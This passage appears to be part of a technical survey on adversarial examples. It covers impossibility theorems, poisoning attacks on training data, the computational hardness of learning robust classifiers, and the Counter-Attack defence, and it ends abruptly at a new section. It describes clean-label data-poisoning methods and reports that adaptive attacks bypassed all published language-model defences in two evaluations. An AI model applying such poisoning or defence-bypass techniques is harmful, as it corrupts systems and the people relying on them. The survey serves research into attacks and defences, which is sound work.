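The factor 2/μ makes the bound weak at realistic sizes. With μ = 1%, ρ = 99% and n = 10,000, it allows about 46,000 changes to an input with only 10,000 coordinates. The bound drops below n only when n exceeds about 212,000.

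The proven running time is also very long. It grows as n¹² times further factors, so for n = 10,000 it is at least 10⁴⁸ steps, more than trying every 128-bit key would take. The exponent comes from generous estimates in the proof, and the attack on the secret pattern needs only about 10⁸ runs of the classifier. Still, although the theorem rules out security against all polynomial-time attackers, it doesn't show that every classifier of a given size can be attacked with little computation.

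### A nearly optimal attack

Etesami and colleagues removed the factor 2/μ by measuring changes in p as ratios. Under the original rule, a coordinate that takes p from 0.1% to 0 may look too unimportant to change, but after that no error is possible. Under the new rule, the attacker acts when a coordinate would multiply or divide p by at least e^λ, for a small number λ. A fall to 0 is an infinite ratio, so the attacker always prevents it. (If p becomes too small to estimate, the attacker gives up, but this rarely happens.)

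The number of changes follows from tracking ln p, which has to rise by ln(1/μ) in total for p to go from μ to 1. Each change contributes at least λ, while each of the n coordinates loses at most λ²/2 on average through chance. So the expected number of changes T satisfies

λT − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ),

and the best choice of λ gives T ≤ √(2n · ln(1/μ)). For n = 10,000 and μ = 1%, this is about 304 changes, compared with the 46,000 of the earlier bound. An unbounded attacker needs up to about 117 on average. If the attacker must stay within a fixed budget and may fail with probability δ, the bound is of order √(n · ln(1/(μδ))), which is optimal up to a constant factor. The running time is polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/δ, so the attack works even when the error rate is as low as one over a polynomial in n.

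The result also holds when changes to some coordinates count more than changes to others, and for Gaussian inputs when distance is the sum of the absolute changes. It is weaker for Gaussian inputs under straight-line distance, where the efficient attack moves the input by about n^¼, times logarithmic factors, while an unbounded attacker needs a distance that doesn't grow with n. Etesami and colleagues proved a similar, non-optimal result for points on a high-dimensional sphere. In these cases the change is still small relative to the length of the input, but limiting the attacker's computing power might force a larger change than an unbounded attacker would need.

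### Poisoning the training data

The theorem applies more widely to poisoning attacks, in which the attacker alters the training data instead of the input, because training examples are usually modelled as independent draws. A training set of m examples therefore has a product distribution with m coordinates, even if each example is a photograph whose pixels depend on each other.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved the result for deterministic learning algorithms that run in polynomial time. The attacker picks a bad outcome, such as a wrong answer on a particular test image, that happens for some fraction μ of random training sets. The bound is the same as before, with m in place of n. Every substituted example has a correct label, so checking labels won't expose the attack. The attacker can also make the substitutions as the data arrives, without knowing what comes later.

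Suppose a model trained on a million randomly drawn examples has a 10% chance of misclassifying a certain image. Under the original bound, an attacker can raise that chance to 99% by replacing about 46,000 examples, or 4.6%. The improved attack needs to replace only about 2,100 on average. But to estimate the chance of error, the attacker has to retrain the model on many random training sets for each example considered, which is infeasible for a large model.

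Some defences against poisoning have proofs, which are consistent with the theorem. Etesami and colleagues point out that those defences limit a model's overall error, whereas this attack makes a particular bad outcome more likely.

### Signed inputs, images and text

The theorem does not apply to signed inputs because their coordinates depend strongly on each other. The signature has to match both the picture and the key. If the attacker draws the remaining bits independently, almost every random ending has an invalid signature and the classifier flags it, so p looks like 0 whatever the attacker does. The attacker could get useful estimates by instead generating endings with a new key and a valid signature for the changed picture, but the real input still carries the old key, and replacing it would exceed the budget.

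This problem doesn't arise when the coordinates are independent, because the rest of the real input is then a typical random ending, whatever the attacker has changed so far. Etesami and colleagues also cover dependent coordinates, but only if the later ones are generated after the attacker's changes and respond to them, as happens in a coin-tossing protocol but not in a finished photograph.

Photographs and sentences don't follow product distributions, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and each word limits what can follow. But dependence alone doesn't make a classifier safe. The coordinates of a point on a sphere are also dependent, and an efficient attack exists there. To protect a classifier, the dependence has to hide what the attacker needs to know, as a digital signature does.

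Concentration of measure also seems unlikely to explain why image classifiers are vulnerable. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a way to estimate it from image datasets in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), they found that concentration would allow far more robust classifiers than the best existing ones, so it could account for only a small part of the vulnerability. Their estimates came from a heuristic, but a more accurate method in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) strengthened the conclusion.

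*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal et al., 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data occupy a tiny part of the input space, except in trivial cases such as always guessing a very common class. The paper calls such data "concentrated", but this meaning is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, in which the data are so spread out that nearly every point is close to every large set. Human vision is robust to small changes, which suggests that natural images occupy such small regions.

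In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same images to several resolutions. As the resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, which violates the assumptions of most of the impossibility theorems. Yet adversarial examples became easier to construct, even for models designed to be robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks. If it is the design of the networks, a different kind of classifier might avoid the problem without any limit on the attacker's computing power.

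## When is a robust classifier too expensive to learn?

A robust classifier may exist for a task, and even run quickly, while finding it from examples takes more computation than any defender has. Bubeck and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a possible reason why defences kept failing. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The best defence of the time classified fewer than half of its images correctly when an attacker could make tiny changes, while ordinary models scored above 95% on unchanged images. Bubeck and colleagues listed four mutually exclusive explanations:

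- No robust classifier exists.
- Identifying a robust classifier takes too many training examples.
- A modest number of examples would do, but the computation is intractable.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Human vision suggests that robust classifiers exist for images. Bubeck and colleagues argued that the obstacle to learning them could be computation and was probably not a shortage of data.

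### Few examples are enough if time is unlimited

Suppose the learner has a finite family F of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. The learner tests every candidate on the training data, counting an example as an error if any change within the perturbation budget makes the candidate wrong, and keeps the candidate with the fewest errors. Suppose changes within that budget can make the best candidate wrong on a share δ of all inputs. Bubeck and colleagues proved that this procedure finds a classifier for which the share is at most δ + δ′, with a number of examples of order

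(δ + δ′)/δ′² · log|F|.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, one of which never errs under attack. The chance that a candidate that fails on more than 1% of inputs classifies 70,000 random examples correctly under attack is at most 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰. The chance that any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates does so despite failing that often is below one in 10,000. So 70,000 examples are enough, but the learner has to test 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, each against every allowed change.

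The result extends to continuous families. If a neural network with m weights and ℓ layers can generate data close to that of each class, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to mℓ. For a generator with a billion weights, this is a lot of data, but not an exponential amount.

### A rule hidden from statistics

Bubeck and colleagues used Michael Kearns's statistical query model to show that the computation can be intractable. In this model, the learner has no access to individual examples and can only query averages, such as the share of examples with label 1 and a positive third coordinate. Each answer may be off by up to τ. Estimating an average to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples, and T queries correspond to about T/τ² examples. Most standard learning methods can work this way, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks.

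Restricting the learner makes an unconditional proof of hardness possible. Hardness results for unrestricted learners need unproved assumptions at least as strong as P ≠ NP, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains.

The hard task starts from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, which looks the same in every direction. The designer picks a few directions at random and replaces the bell curve along them with a different distribution for each class. These two distributions are far enough apart that anyone who knows the directions can classify an input even after a small change. But both match the bell curve in their mean, variance and many higher moments, so a query reveals almost nothing unless it happens to be aligned with the hidden directions. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the learner needs a number of queries exponential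 in a power of d, even if the answers are more precise than any polynomial-size data set could make them.

At this point ordinary learning is as hard as robust learning. To make ordinary learning easy, the construction adds one coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear rule that reads this coordinate classifies every unaltered input correctly. An attacker who can move the input by ρ can remove this difference between the classes, and the classifier then has to rely on the hidden directions.

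This version has two weaknesses. First, the robust classifier tolerates changes of only about (log d)^0.49 in straight-line distance, while a typical input has length √d. With a million dimensions, and ignoring constants, the tolerated change is 3.6 and the input length is 1,000. Second, the proof doesn't cover methods that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification. Some problems that are exponentially hard in the query model are easy for such methods, although the only known ones reduce to solving linear equations over finite fields. Bubeck and colleagues believed that their task was hard for every efficient algorithm but couldn't prove it.

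### Cryptography in place of the query model

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) addressed both weaknesses but relies on a cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. The classifier must tell these two kinds of string apart.

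A generator that turns 500-bit seeds into 1,000-bit outputs can produce at most 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Fewer than 2⁹⁶⁹ strings lie within 100 bit flips of an output, so a random string has less than one chance in a billion of being that close. A classifier with unlimited computation can find the nearest output and answer "generated" if it is at most 50 flips away. An attacker who can flip 50 bits can then fool it only on the rare random strings within 100 flips of an output. In general, such a classifier tolerates flips in a constant fraction of the bits, a change whose Euclidean size is comparable to that of the input itself. An efficient classifier barely beats guessing, even with no attacker.

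The robust classifier in this construction takes too much computation to run. To make it easy to run but hard to learn, Bubeck and colleagues needed a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognise. They chose the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, the product of two large primes. At each step it keeps the root that is itself a square modulo N, and outputs 1 if that root is odd and 0 if it is even. With N = 77 and a starting value of 4, the roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4, which give the bits 1, 1, 0, 0.

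Someone who knows the two primes can recompute these bits from the seed, which is part of the input, and check whether they match. To someone without the primes, the bits look random if it is hard to tell squares modulo N from certain other numbers (the quadratic residuosity assumption). A learner needs only about as many examples as the primes have bits, by the argument about families of candidates. But an efficient learner that did noticeably better than chance on all such tasks would refute the assumption. As before, adding a bit that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

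Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan found a gap in this construction. The holder of the primes needs the seed intact, but an attacker may flip bits in it. The holder can try every combination of flips, but a 1,000-bit seed has about 166 million combinations of three flips and more than 10⁴¹ of 20. The efficient classifier therefore tolerates only a constant number of flips. Encoding the input with an error-correcting code fixes this, and Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged the fix in the 2019 version of their work.

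### Too expensive to run or too expensive to learn

Degwekar and colleagues built simpler tasks that separate these two problems. They also distinguished both from cases where no robust classifier exists and cases where learning one takes too many examples.

Let g be a function that turns an n-bit string x into one bit. The two classes are

class 0: (0, Encode(x, g(x)))

class 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − g(x))),

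where Encode is an error-correcting code. The first bit gives away the label, so ordinary classification is trivial. An attacker sets that bit to 0 on every input. The classifier then has to decode the rest, compute g(x) and compare it with the bit stored next to x. The decoding works even if the attacker also flips an eighth of the encoded bits.

If no efficient algorithm can predict g(x) noticeably better than by guessing, a robust classifier exists, but none runs efficiently. A randomly chosen g usually has this property, so this case needs no cryptography. Suppose instead that g is a pseudorandom function, which is easy to compute with a secret key and looks random without it. Anyone with the key then has an efficient robust classifier, but no efficient learner can do better than chance against this attack. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, so the construction relies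 on the weakest standard assumption in cryptography and no longer on a particular problem in number theory.

Robust learning can fail even when the learner understands the data well enough to generate new examples, which it can't do in the pseudorandom version. Degwekar and colleagues showed this with a task based on learning parity with noise, the problem of solving linear equations over bits when some of the given answers are wrong. Class 0 consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and class 1 consists of the same codewords with every bit reversed. From clean examples, a learner can easily work out the code, classify unaltered inputs and generate new ones. But once an attacker adds random errors, no efficient learner can tell the classes apart.

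An efficient robust classifier also exists for this task if the designer creates the code together with a trapdoor, but it is less robust than an inefficient one. With inputs of 10,000 bits and the constants in their outline, the classifier with the trapdoor tolerates about 10 flipped bits, while one with unlimited computation tolerates about 1,000. Degwekar and colleagues gave a parallel construction from learning with errors, a related problem that uses arithmetic modulo a larger number.

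Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that any hard learning problem can be turned into one where a robust classifier is hard to learn. They repeated every bit of the input 2k + 1 times and appended the label. An attacker who can flip k bits can erase the label but can't change the majority in any block of repeated bits, so learning to withstand the attack means solving the original problem. The result assumes that a hard learning problem exists, which is slightly weaker than assuming that one-way functions exist.

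### Failure to learn as a source of cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. One-way functions exist if some classifier is right on at least 90% of inputs whatever the attacker does, but one efficient attack keeps every efficiently learned classifier at 60% or below.

The proof runs the attack on random examples of each class, which produces two collections of altered inputs. The collections differ, because the robust classifier can tell them apart, but no efficient learner can do so, since it would then be a classifier that resists the attack. Cryptographers already knew how to build a one-way function from any two such collections that an efficient program can sample.

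Some tasks would even let us build public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the recipient can decrypt it. To send the bit 1, the sender draws an example of class 1 and runs the attack on it. The recipient recovers the bit by running the robust classifier on the result. This requires that senders can generate fresh examples and that the recipient can create the task and its robust classifier together. Either may be impossible when the task occurs naturally.

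Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result because either an efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier or cryptographers get a new tool. They would find it very surprising if image classification yielded public-key encryption, so they suggest, optimistically, that robust classifiers for natural tasks are learnable and nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

The theorem applies only when a single attack works on every learned classifier without looking at it, like setting the label bit to 0. Attacks on neural networks usually adapt to the model, and Degwekar and colleagues say they can't derive one-way functions from the failure of learners against adaptive attacks. Robust image classifiers could therefore be intractable to learn, in the sense that matters in practice, without yielding any cryptography. Finding a one-way function in photographs would be odd, but it would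 be consistent with most cryptographers' belief that such functions exist.

### When the examples run out first

For some simple tasks, no amount of computation makes up for information missing from the data. Gourdeau and colleagues considered two possible rules, one that labels each string by its first bit and one that labels it by its second. If the two bits are always equal in the data, no number of examples shows which rule is right. An attacker who flips one of these bits creates an input on which the rules disagree, so any classifier mislabels that input under one of the rules. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that a single flip causes this kind of failure for every nontrivial class of rules if the learner must work for any distribution of inputs.

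A learner can lack the information it needs even when inputs are uniformly random. Suppose the inputs are strings of 1,000 bits, and a rule outputs 1 only if 40 particular bits are all ones. A random string satisfies the rule about once in a trillion times, so a million training examples will almost certainly all have the label 0, and a rule about 40 other bits would fit them equally well. On more than half of all inputs, an attacker who can flip 20 bits can satisfy one rule but not the other. The learner's classifier therefore fails on more than a quarter of inputs for at least one of the two rules.

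Rules of this kind (monotone conjunctions) can be learned robustly from a polynomial number of examples when the perturbation budget is below about log n, but not when it is above. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) shows that the number of examples must grow exponentially with the budget.

These results are compatible with the claim that few examples suffice, because Gourdeau and colleagues judge a classifier by the true label of the changed input, whereas Bubeck and colleagues use the label of the original. Under the original-label rule, the 40-bit task is trivial, because a classifier that always answers 0 is almost never wrong, and the two-bit task has no robust classifier, because 10 could have come from 11 or from 00. For photographs the two rules agree, so the learner can apply the original label to nearby inputs. The limits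 that Gourdeau and colleagues found are therefore less worrying for images than they first appear.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that, under the original-label rule, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case over distributions. Both are measured for a class of classifiers with a given VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Their learner trains a robust model on each of many random subsets of the data, keeping each example with probability one half, and takes a majority vote.

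A learner that uses robust training as a black box may have to run it many times. The number of runs depends on the dual VC dimension, a measure of complexity that can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri report that Montasser proved that, for some classes, such learners need that many runs however many examples are available. Each run may itself take a lot of computation.

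### Too little memory

Memory can also be the scarce resource. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) takes its method from the bounded-storage model, a branch of cryptography in which security depends on an opponent's limited memory. In the paper's task, the defender has the limited memory.

In a simplified version, each input contains the label three times, encrypted under three very long keys. The attacker can alter one of the three copies, and the distance measure determines which. A model that stores all three keys decrypts every copy and takes a majority vote, so it is always right. A model with room for only one key is also safe if its designer knows beforehand which copies the attacker can't alter. But if the attacker chooses the distance measure after training, they can pick one that lets them replace the copy the model reads.

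With n copies and keys of size ℓ, a model of size about ℓ is enough when the distance measure is known in advance. If it isn't, an efficient attacker defeats every efficient classifier smaller than nℓ/2, so at n = 10,000 the model must be at least 5,000 times larger. Uncertainty about the measure is realistic, since a person may overlook a few altered pixels, a slight shift or a small rotation, and no single distance measure covers all of these. The encrypted labels, however, are as artificial as the other constructions.

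### From constructed tasks to real networks

Most tasks built to make robust learning computationally hard combine a fragile feature that gives the label with a robust rule that is hard to find. CIFAR-10 has something like the fragile feature. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) removed the 512 directions along which its images vary most. Only about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network trained on it classified about 85% of test images correctly. When they kept the 16 directions with the most variation and the ones with little, but removed those in between, ordinary accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy was 35%.

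It is less clear that the robust rule is hard to find for computational reasons. Prach and Lampert attribute the difficulty to a lack of data. In their task, a tiny coordinate gives the label, and the robust rule is an arbitrary function of the other coordinates. With 22 other coordinates, there are about 4.2 million possible settings, so 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them, and robust accuracy stays below 51% on average. This is compatible with Hanneke and Shaeiri's result, because arbitrary functions have an enormous VC dimension and would take as much data to learn even without an attacker.

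On CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the training data, with computation held fixed, raised the share of images proven robust by about five percentage points. More computation alone helped much less, and the benefit levelled off. Their networks could fit the training images almost perfectly under attack but did much worse on new ones.

More data steadily improves results on CIFAR-10, unlike on the pseudorandom task, where an efficient learner stays at chance with any polynomial amount of data. A milder computational barrier could still exist on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert could test only algorithms that are practical to run, and a learner with unlimited time might need far fewer images. The apparent shortage of data may therefore be partly a result of using an efficient algorithm.

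Direct estimates of the computation are similarly ambiguous. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted scaling laws to 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 and predicted that matching human robustness with the methods of the time would take thousands of years on a leading supercomputer. This could mean that the problem is intractable or that the methods are poor. The paper calls for more efficient training algorithms and better architectures.

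There are several rival explanations of adversarial examples. One early hypothesis, which *Feature Averaging* (2024) reviews, is that networks are nearly linear, which lets many tiny input changes add up. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks learn patterns that predict the label but don't survive small changes to the input. *Feature Averaging* proves that, in one theoretical setting, gradient descent learns fragile features even though more robust ones exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the problem to networks packing more features into their internal representations than those representations have dimensions, which makes the features interfere with each other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that such packing is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. *Why Does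 Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links the packing to fragile patterns, since a network that gives up those patterns under robust training has fewer features to pack.

Most of these accounts are compatible with the computational one, because they describe what a trained network does, while the theorems are about whether an efficient learner could have found a better classifier. Bubeck and colleagues wrote that the most important question for their thesis is whether hardness can be proved for natural data. They considered this particularly difficult because nobody agrees on what the distribution of natural images looks like.

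## Is training a robust network harder than attacking it?

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Samuele Marro and Michele Lombardi studied the worst case, which let them avoid the question of what natural data look like. They proved that finding parameters that make a network robust is, in general, harder than attacking a network, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds.

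### One question inside another

The perturbation budget is now a distance ε, usually the largest change to any single coordinate. An attacker who faces a fixed network f and an input x asks:

Does there exist an x′ within ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)?

A defender can still choose the network's parameters θ, and asks:

Do there exist parameters θ such that, for all x′ within ε of x, f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x)?

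An attacker who finds an adversarial example x′ can prove that it works by showing it. A defender can't prove that a network is robust just by showing its parameters θ, because there could be an adversarial example that nobody has tried. If the inputs are 30-bit strings and the attacker may change every bit, checking the defender's answer by brute force takes about a billion runs of the network.

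The attacker's question belongs to NP, because a proposed solution is quick to check. The defender's question belongs to the next level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₂ᵖ, which contains every problem of the form "does there exist a y such that, for all z, A(y, z) holds?", where y and z have polynomial length and a computer can check A in polynomial time.

An equivalent definition uses an oracle, an imaginary device that solves any NP problem in one step. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems whose solutions a computer could check in polynomial time with the oracle's help. Here the oracle would be a perfect attacker. The defender could use it to check immediately whether a given θ is robust, but would still have to search for a robust θ.

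Each further switch between "exists" and "for all" gives a higher level. Most complexity theorists believe that every level contains problems that the level below does not, but nobody has proved it. This conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, every level of the hierarchy would equal P, so both the attacker's and the defender's problems would have polynomial-time algorithms.

### Turning a formula into a network

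A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. To show that attacking networks is NP-hard, Marro and Lombardi translated logical formulas into ReLU networks. These networks combine addition and multiplication by constants with the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). If μ is the smallest possible gap between two different values, then

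(ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − μ)) / μ

is 0 when t ≤ 0 and 1 when t ≥ μ, so it turns a number into a bit. The logical operations are then simple. NOT t is 1 − t, "s OR t" is true when s + t > 0, and "s AND t" is true when s + t − 1 > 0.

Take the formula

R = (a OR y) AND (NOT y OR z) AND (b OR NOT z),

where a and b are parameters of the network and y and z are its inputs. The original input is (½, ½) and ε is ½, so the attacker can set y and z to anything between 0 and 1. The network treats values above ½ as true and the rest as false. It always answers 0 on the original input. On any other input it answers 1 if R is true and 0 if R is false. An adversarial example is therefore an input that makes R true.

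| Parameters | What remains of R | Inputs (y, z) that make R true | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | y AND (NOT y OR z) AND NOT z | none | yes |
| a = 0, b = 1 | y AND (NOT y OR z) | (1, 1) | no |
| a = 1, b = 0 | (NOT y OR z) AND NOT z | (0, 0) | no |
| a = 1, b = 1 | NOT y OR z | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | no |

An attacker facing a = 1 and b = 0 needs only the input (0, 0). The defender needs parameters that make all four inputs fail as attacks, and only a = b = 0 does this.

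The same translation works for a formula of any size. An algorithm that could always tell whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example near a given input could therefore tell whether any formula is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem. This gives the first theorem, that attacking a ReLU network is NP-complete. Proving that no adversarial example exists is complete for coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer is quick to check.

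For the second theorem, the formula's variables come in two groups, as in the table. The first becomes parameters and the second becomes inputs. Stockmeyer showed in 1976 that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula false for every setting of the second. Finding parameters that make a ReLU network robust at even one input is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Both theorems assume that every input has a fixed number of bits, as digital images do. Without such a limit, an adversarial example might take unboundedly many digits to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) found this gap in earlier proofs about a related problem and repaired it. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-hard even for networks as narrow as width four, when they run repeatedly on their own output.

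The second theorem also has to restrict which parameters the defender may use. Otherwise the defender could choose a network that ignores its input and always gives the same answer, which is perfectly robust. In the proof, the only adjustable parameters are the bits that stand for the formula's variables. Developers can normally adjust every weight, so making a real network robust at one input is trivial, and the phrase "even at one input" sounds more alarming than it should. In practice, the difficulty is making a network accurate and robust on many inputs at once.

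### A defence that attacks its own input

The second theorem applies only to defenders who must fix the parameters in advance. Marro and Lombardi also proposed Counter-Attack, a defence that does its work after the input arrives. Given a network f and a radius ε, it handles each input x in three steps:

1. Compute the answer f(x).
2. Run an exact attack on x, meaning one that finds an adversarial example within ε whenever one exists.
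3. If the attack succeeds, flag x. Otherwise return f(x).

Suppose an attacker changes x into some x′ within ε, and f gives x′ a different answer. Distance is symmetric, so x is also within ε of x′. That makes x an adversarial example for x′, and Counter-Attack flags x′. Within this radius even an unbounded attacker can't get a changed answer accepted. (The published theorem refers to changes of at least ε, but its proof covers changes of up to ε.)

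For example, suppose the input is one brightness value between 0 and 1, f answers "light" above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, and ε is 0.1. Counter-Attack flags roughly everything between 0.4 and 0.6. An attacker who starts from 0.38 has to move the input past 0.6, a change of more than 0.22, before Counter-Attack accepts the answer "light".

The same holds in higher dimensions. If Counter-Attack accepts two inputs with different answers, they must be more than 2ε apart (ignoring rounding), because otherwise the point halfway between them would need to have both answers. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (Tramer, 2022) similarly proves that any classifier robust at distance ε/2 gives a detector robust at distance ε, though the detector may be very slow.

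However, Counter-Attack also flags legitimate inputs near a decision boundary, and a person or another system has to handle them. If f is fragile everywhere, Counter-Attack flags every input. Marro and Lombardi therefore present it as a complement to robust training.

Running Counter-Attack is NP-hard, because it includes an exact attack. An attacker with a budget ε′ larger than ε must find an x′ that gets a wrong answer and whose neighbours within ε all get the same answer. This is again an "exists" followed by a "for all", and Marro and Lombardi proved that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This reverses the asymmetry, because the attacker's problem is now one level above the defender's in the polynomial hierarchy. No defence can create a larger gap, because Marro and Lombardi also showed that attacking a classifier is at most one level harder than running it.

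This is also a worst-case result. If ε′ is much larger than ε, fooling Counter-Attack may be easy, since the attacker can move well inside the region of another class. The proof also starts from an input that Counter-Attack would flag even without an attack, so it doesn't show that attacks are hard when they start from inputs Counter-Attack accepts.

### What a heuristic attack can certify

Exact attacks are too slow for large networks, so a practical version of Counter-Attack would use a heuristic attack. If the heuristic attack finds an adversarial example within ε, the network is not robust at that input, so every flag is correct. But if it finds none, it may have missed one, so the accepted answers have no certificate.

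Counter-Attack also loses the reversed asymmetry when it uses a polynomial-time attack, because it is then a polynomial-time classifier and fooling it is a problem in NP, as with any other such classifier. Methods that compute a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example have the opposite weakness. They may fail to certify a robust input, though they never certify a fragile one.

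Marro and Lombardi measured how much accuracy is lost by using a heuristic. They used about 2,250 test images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each collection, they trained three small architectures with three methods, two of which were designed for robustness. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters.

They ran seven heuristic attacks on every image, the simplest of which only added random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example. They then used MIPVerify, an exact solver, to find the true boundary distance, which is the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the network's classification.

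The heuristic attacks overestimated this distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average, depending on the image collection and the attack settings. The error was smaller than one brightness step of an ordinary digital image in more than 98% of cases on CIFAR-10 and about 80% on MNIST. A straight line fitted to the heuristic distances also predicted the true ones closely, with an average R² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

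If the attacks overestimated by a predictable amount, such as 10%, Counter-Attack could correct the error by reducing every estimate. Marro and Lombardi tested a correction meant to leave the estimate too high for only 1% of images. On images they had not used to fit the correction, the actual share was between 0.91% and 1.30% in 35 of 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and about 4% in the other.

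The heuristics also needed far less computation. The exact solver, the more thorough heuristic attacks and the test runs together took about 45,000 core-hours, or a little over one core-hour per image-network pair. The faster heuristic settings took about eight hours in total on one desktop computer, or less than a second per pair.

The comparison has two limitations. It leaves out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver couldn't establish the exact distance, and these may have been the hardest. It also uses ordinary test images, whereas a real attacker would look for inputs on which the heuristic attacks do badly. An average error of a few percent doesn't show how rare or hard to find such inputs are.

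### Does worst-case hardness matter?

Marro and Lombardi chose the networks in their proofs because those networks encode formulas, and they acknowledge that they didn't consider how likely such networks are to arise naturally. Robust learning has been proven hard on average only for special tasks, such as those of Degwekar and colleagues.

Defenders may be able to get around Σ₂ᵖ-hardness in practice, just as attackers get around NP-hardness. Attacks on real networks succeed every day, and in the experiment above, fast heuristics came within a few percent of the best possible attack.

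In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current network and adjusts its parameters to resist the examples found. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) explains that computing the exact worst case at each step is infeasible, so developers approximate it. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), many experiments have shown that this is an effective way to train robust networks.

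Marro and Lombardi reply with an analogy from satisfiability solving. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, but *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes how solvers became standard tools for problems such as hardware verification, where formulas can have tens of thousands of variables. Quantified formulas, which contain "for all" as well as "exists", have proved much harder in practice. *Message passing for quantified Boolean formulas* (2012) reports that the best solvers of the time could handle hard random formulas with 600 variables if the formulas were ordinary, but only 60 if they were quantified. *Solving Quantified Boolean Formulas with Few Existential Variables* (Eriksson, Lagerkvist and colleagues, 2024) still describes solvers for quantified formulas as "not nearly as advanced".

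Recent results fit this pattern, with some complications. *The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026) reports that the winner of a competition's main track solved 154 of 306 quantified formulas within 15 minutes each. The organisers had removed new formulas that every solver could solve, which lowered the score. In one family, whose formulas switch only once between "for all" and "exists", 9 of 16 were not solved by any solver. These had about 428,000 variables on average. In another family with a single switch but only about 1,600 variables, every formula was solved by at least one solver. Size evidently matters as well as the extra quantifier. Part of the gap may also be temporary, since *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) points out that research on quantified formulas is much younger.

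The analogy makes it plausible that robust training is harder than attacking in practice, but it isn't direct evidence about neural networks. For direct evidence, Marro and Lombardi point to the many published defences that were broken by slightly modified versions of existing attacks. Defences for language models have failed too. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed all eight published defences in one 2025 evaluation and all twelve in another, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

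These failures have other possible causes, some of which Marro and Lombardi list. An attacker can study the finished model and concentrate on one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. The attacker would keep these advantages even if both computational problems were easy.

The CIFAR-10 results of Prach and Lampert also suggest a different obstacle, since their networks had trouble with new images. The second theorem is about finding parameters that are robust at given inputs and doesn't address how that robustness carries over to other inputs.

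## How large a computing advantage guarantees an attack or a defence?

A defender can't work out how much computing power is enough just from knowing that one problem lies a level above another in the polynomial hierarchy. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker and the defender explicit circuit sizes and examines how far apart these must be before one side can be sure of winning. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, October 2026 version) sharpens the answer. Both results involve a quadratic gap, in which the stronger side's circuit size is roughly the square of the weaker side's.

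In both papers, the attacker may send any input, with no perturbation budget. The defender can flag suspicious inputs, so an attack has to look like ordinary data.

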